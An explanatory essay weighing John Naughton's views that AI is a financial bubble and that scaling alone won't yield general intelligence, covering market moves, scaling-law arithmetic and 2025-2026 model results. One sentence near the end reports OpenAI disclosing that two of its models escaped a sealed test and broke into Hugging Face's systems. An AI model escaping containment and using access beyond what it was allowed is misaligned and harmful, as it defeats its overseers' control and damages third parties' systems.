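Naughton argued most fully that AI was in a bubble in his April 2024 article *From boom to burst, the AI bubble is only heading in one direction*. A reader had asked whether this was true and how anyone would know. He answered with a standard account in which bubbles pass through displacement, boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic.

Displacement happens when something new persuades investors that the future will be different. For AI, that was the release of ChatGPT. In the boom, money pours in, and companies that had held back join because they fear missing out. In *More bubble signs*, Coggan uses an idea from the financier George Soros to explain how booms can feed themselves. Confidence leads companies to order more of what the booming industry makes, and the orders then seem to justify the confidence.

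Euphoria is the stage when investors abandon caution, and Naughton thought AI had reached it. He pointed to the enormous sums under discussion and to the faith that more data and computing power would produce superintelligence. In the profit-taking stage, shrewd investors sell while prices are high. Naughton saw few profits to take, because hardware makers were almost the only companies making real money from AI. Panic comes when something makes investors lose confidence and they all try to sell at once. He didn't know what would trigger it, but he was sure the bubble would burst, because nothing grows exponentially for ever.

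The weakness of this scheme is that a sound investment boom starts the same way. A new technology appears, investors put money into it and prices rise. The boom is a bubble only if later profits fall short, which nobody can observe in advance. The argument from exponential growth also doesn't show that a crash is coming, since growth can level off without one. Naughton's better evidence was the gap between what companies were spending on AI and what anyone except the hardware makers was earning from it.

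### Has it burst?

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index weighted heavily towards technology companies, closed at about 16,175 on the day before Naughton's column appeared. On 4 December 2026 it stood at 24,187, according to "U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens..." (Xinhua, December 2026), a gain of about 50%.

Naughton still held this view in *Monday 22 June, 2026*, a post on Memex. He quoted a line attributed to the economist John Maynard Keynes, that markets are moved "by animal spirits, and not by reason", and wrote beneath it "C.f. the current AI 'investment' bubble". The quotation marks around "investment" suggest that he saw much of the spending as speculation. Keynes used "animal spirits" to mean the urge to act that leads businesses to invest when they can't calculate the return, and the building of data centres fits that description fairly well.

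Share prices fell that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months..." (The Next Web, November 2026). Chip companies did worse, and their main share index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to "Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month..." (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

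Nvidia's profits are the best evidence against a bubble, since many companies in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s had none. Xinhua reported in "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth" (November 2026) that Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter on revenue of $115.8 billion. That revenue was more than eight times the figure for the 2023 quarter that had impressed Naughton.

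But Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' spending, and those customers still have to earn the money back. Coggan estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $1.5 trillion over 2026 and 2027, and notes that Google spent $6 billion more cash than it took in during the second quarter of 2026. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in its annual report that such commitments were outpacing earnings (quoted on the blog West Coast Stat Views, 2026).

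Companies are increasingly borrowing to cover the difference. "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then uses the money to buy its chips. The chipmaker records a sale, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. Nvidia's profits therefore don't contradict the Bank's warning, and they would fall quickly if its customers lost confidence or could no longer borrow.

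Naughton gave no date for the panic and no figure for the fall, so his prediction is hard to prove wrong. It would be reasonable to call it correct if share prices fell much further than they did in the autumn and stayed down, and if companies also cut their spending on data centres because the returns had not come. For comparison, the Nasdaq lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. By early December 2026 the index had been through an ordinary correction, and Nvidia's sales were still doubling each year. This looks more like what Naughton called profit-taking than what he called panic.

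The size of any crash would also matter. The Nasdaq would have to fall about 41% from its October record to return to its April 2024 level. If it fell by less, Naughton could fairly say that a bubble had burst, but not that shares were already too expensive when he wrote.

If the AI bubble burst, it would hurt more than just shareholders. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware was running $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP, and that data centres had added an estimated 319,000 construction jobs beyond the normal trend. The crash of 2000 destroyed about $5 trillion in market value, by Morningstar's account, but left behind the cables on which the modern internet grew. Data centres and their power supplies could likewise remain useful, but the chips, which account for much of the cost, go out of date within a few years.

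## Can bigger language models become generally intelligent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would go well beyond that. For several years the industry pursued both mainly through scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), data and computing power. Naughton doubted that scaling would be enough, but he was more cautious about this than about the bubble.

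Before ChatGPT, in *Why is Google so alarmed by the prospect of a sentient machine?*, Naughton passed on sceptics' complaint that OpenAI had needed "unconscionable amounts of computing power" to produce GPT-3, a machine that could communicate like a youngish human. In the summer of 2023, when the parrot puzzle changed his mind about reasoning, he reported the "conventional wisdom" that language models lack knowledge of the world. He added "We need to watch this space", so he did not quite commit himself to that view.

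Naughton was sharper in his April 2024 article on the bubble, where he described the belief that more data and computing power would suffice for superintelligence as "an article of faith". The belief could still turn out to be true, but it is fair to question the evidence for it, as he did.

### What a tenfold increase buys

They had scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as it grows. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted this formula to the results:

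L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers calculate L by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over the text. A model that was always certain and right would score zero, but no model can do this because people can continue most sentences in several ways. E is the error that would therefore remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

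Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula, and then multiplying both by ten and by a hundred, gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power | Error above the floor (L − E) | Total error (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
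| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.062 | 1.752 |

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much. This lowers the total error, L, by about 6%, from 1.937 to 1.814. The model's uncertainty falls from the equivalent of a choice among about 6.9 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 6.1. The avoidable part of the error halves, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase in computing power.

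The exact constants are disputed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula and put the floor at about 1.82. With its constants, the same tenfold rise takes L from 1.97 to 1.89. Returns diminish in much the same way with either set of constants. Both fits used models far smaller than those in the last two rows of the table, so those rows are extrapolations.

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer who doubles a model's parameters has to halve the tokens it is trained on, so there is a best balance between them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that a and b are close to each other, which makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and Google DeepMind's model Gopher had far fewer. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of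 Gopher's size, trained on four times as much text, would do better with the same computing power. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher.

So the belief in scaling was based on more than faith, although the experiment also showed that a bigger model can be a worse use of the money. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, developers now often train small models on far more text than the ratio recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained.

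### Prediction error and ability

A sceptic can argue from the table that progress becomes prohibitively expensive, though a believer can reply that L measures prediction and that a small fall in L may come with a large gain in ability.

Suppose a 500-token passage works through a calculation and ends with the answer. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, the model will go from usually getting it wrong to usually getting it right. If nothing else changes, this improvement lowers the average error over the passage by only 0.004, a thirtieth of the gain from the tenfold rise in the table.

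The same arithmetic can support the sceptic's case, because the formula doesn't show which tokens a larger model will predict better. The model could get better at predicting rarer names and more natural phrasing without improving at calculation.

Researchers use the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Some seem to appear suddenly, which makes them hard to forecast. Part of the suddenness can come from scoring only whole tasks, because a steady improvement on each step can then look like a sudden jump. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the task about 60% of the time.

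In April 2024, there was good evidence that a larger model trained on more text would predict text better, and some reason to expect it to have new abilities. Nobody had comparable evidence that continuing this process would lead to superintelligence, so Naughton's phrase was fair on that point.

Most researchers seem to have agreed with him. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published *Future of AI Research*, which included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents were not a random sample of the field, and industry researchers, who had seen the newest systems, were a minority.

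### After GPT-5

The doubters' case looked strongest that August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. *GPT-5*, a University of Edinburgh commentary from that month, quotes OpenAI's description of the model as "a significant step along the path to AGI" and asks whether AI had reached a plateau. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, describes GPT-5 as slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Within days of the release, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking for the previous model back.

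GPT-5 was a small advance on the models OpenAI had released in the months before it, but a large advance on the original GPT-4. Much of that progress came from methods other than training a bigger model on more text. OpenAI had been using those methods publicly since it released o1 in September 2024.

One of these methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers had already used a version based on people's ratings of replies. The newer version relies heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums and programs, so the supply of human writing no longer limits training in the same way.

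The other method is to use more computing power when the model answers. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of including a correct one. This is only useful if something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this for a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for a newspaper column or a business plan, which is one reason progress has been so uneven.

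"More data and more computing power" therefore no longer describes how AI improves. This makes it hard to judge whether Naughton's 2024 doubt was correct. The labs stopped relying on scale alone, which suggests he was right to question it. But they added the new methods to large language models instead of replacing the models, and these methods also use enormous amounts of computing power. Respondents to the 2025 survey may have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included the new methods.

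### Mathematics and research in 2026

FrontierMath is a test made up of hard mathematics problems, run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its most difficult level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

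Unlike those problems, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture had no known answer. It held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof found by AI, and it passed the proof checker Lean. No model could have copied this disproof from its training text. Sophie Huiberts counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026).

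These results are strong evidence against the idea that systems built on language models can only rearrange what people have written. They have less bearing on the "conventional wisdom" that Naughton reported in 2023, because pure mathematics needs hardly any knowledge of the physical world, and a model could prove a great theorem but still be bad at judging whether a sofa will fit up a staircase.

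OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) gives a better idea of everyday work. It estimates how often the company's agents completed tasks from its researchers without help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

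The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages don't describe research as a whole. If they handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, the doubling since March understates the improvement. They evidently found the agents useful despite the failures, since the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. The University of Edinburgh quotes OpenAI's as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". An agent that fails more than half of the half-day tasks it is given in its developer's own field doesn't yet look highly autonomous. The answer would be different if AGI were defined by the hardest problem a system can solve.

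Some industry leaders have already declared success. In a post reported by Stratechery, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's hardware, as he noted, so he is not a neutral judge. In July Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI advances faster than people can follow. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, replied that he was wrong. Days before Altman spoke, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. That took considerable hacking skill, but we can infer little from it about how general the models' abilities were.

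Researchers inside the labs have also moved on to the question of how AI might get from human level to superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on that subject, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) wrote that human-level AI had been "far-fetched speculation" a decade earlier.

### Naughton's view in 2025 and 2026

Naughton does not appear to have published a verdict on GPT-5, the mathematical results of autumn 2026, or whether AGI is coming. But his columns and blog posts up to July 2026 show that he was taking AI in general more seriously than he had in 2023.

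His column of 6 February 2026 was about AI agents and Moltbook, a social network only for agents. He wrote that an agent could use software, check its results and adapt, "rather like a conscientious intern". He made fun of companies that were "salivating" at the thought of replacing whole workflows, but he did not dispute that agents could do these things. In September OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern".

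Two weeks after that column, in one of the Memex posts that run up to *Friday 6 March, 2026*, Naughton recommended Dan Kagan-Kans's essay *The left is missing out on AI*. He called it "really perceptive" about how the left and academia "are making big mistakes in underestimating AI technology". He was particularly struck by a passage arguing that peer review is too slow for the field. Kagan-Kans thought the split between universities and companies had probably made industry too optimistic and academia too sceptical. If so, the 2025 survey was likely to lean towards doubt, because most of its respondents were academics. Naughton did not apply the criticism to himself, although he was a Cambridge academic who had called chatbots stochastic parrots.

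The same week, he praised a post by the technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox as "topical and wise". She pointed out that England took four centuries after Gutenberg's Bible to begin legislating for national elementary education, and warned that with AI "we may not even have four years". Her warning implies much faster change than the tractor example in his January 2024 column, although she was also saying that institutions change slowly.

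A few days later he also reproduced a passage by a less impressed writer, the economist Brad DeLong, who advised people to treat language models as "very fancy calculators wired to very large libraries". In March Naughton wrote that he had used and paid for Anthropic's Claude "almost from the outset", and that the company's refusal to lift its limits on military use was a very good reason to support it.

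According to the blog directory bubbles.town, Naughton's quotation of the day on 27 May came from Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review. Heaven thought that AI was "far better than a lot of people realize" but still bad at many things people care about, and might stay that way. Naughton added no comment, so the post doesn't show that he agreed, but the quotation fits the rest of what he was recommending. OpenAI's research figures later supported both parts of Heaven's view.

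In June he published *An interesting experiment with LLMs*. A reader had given eight language models the text of a book about Elon Musk and asked each how Karl Marx would analyse Musk. The reader then used Google's NotebookLM to turn the answers into a podcast. Naughton thought this was a "terrific idea" and posted the transcript. It explains Marx's critique of machinery quite clearly, but it turns *Entfremdung*, his word for alienation, into "infremdung". The synthetic presenters also attribute each model's answer to its owner's commercial interests, based on only one answer from each model, and Naughton did not comment on this.

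Naughton came closest to a general statement in his column of 26 June 2026, *What links AI and JMW Turner?* It describes Turner's painting of a steam train coming through mist towards the viewer, with a hare running ahead of it on the track, and compares people to the hare and AI to the train. Naughton distanced himself somewhat from the idea that AI is the future, calling it a certainty that had "gripped our ruling elites". But by the end he was himself saying that "something is coming", and that nobody could make out what.

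His reason was that all AI systems are "black boxes", with opacity "baked into" their design. In his early writing on ChatGPT, he had insisted that chatbots involved no "black magic". The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was about the procedure and the later one is about what happens inside the network, but Naughton had changed his view of which point readers most needed to hear. The column makes no prediction about AGI, and opacity is not evidence that AGI will arrive, because an opaque system can still have narrow limits. But opacity makes those limits harder to predict, which also makes it harder to be sure that AGI won't arrive.
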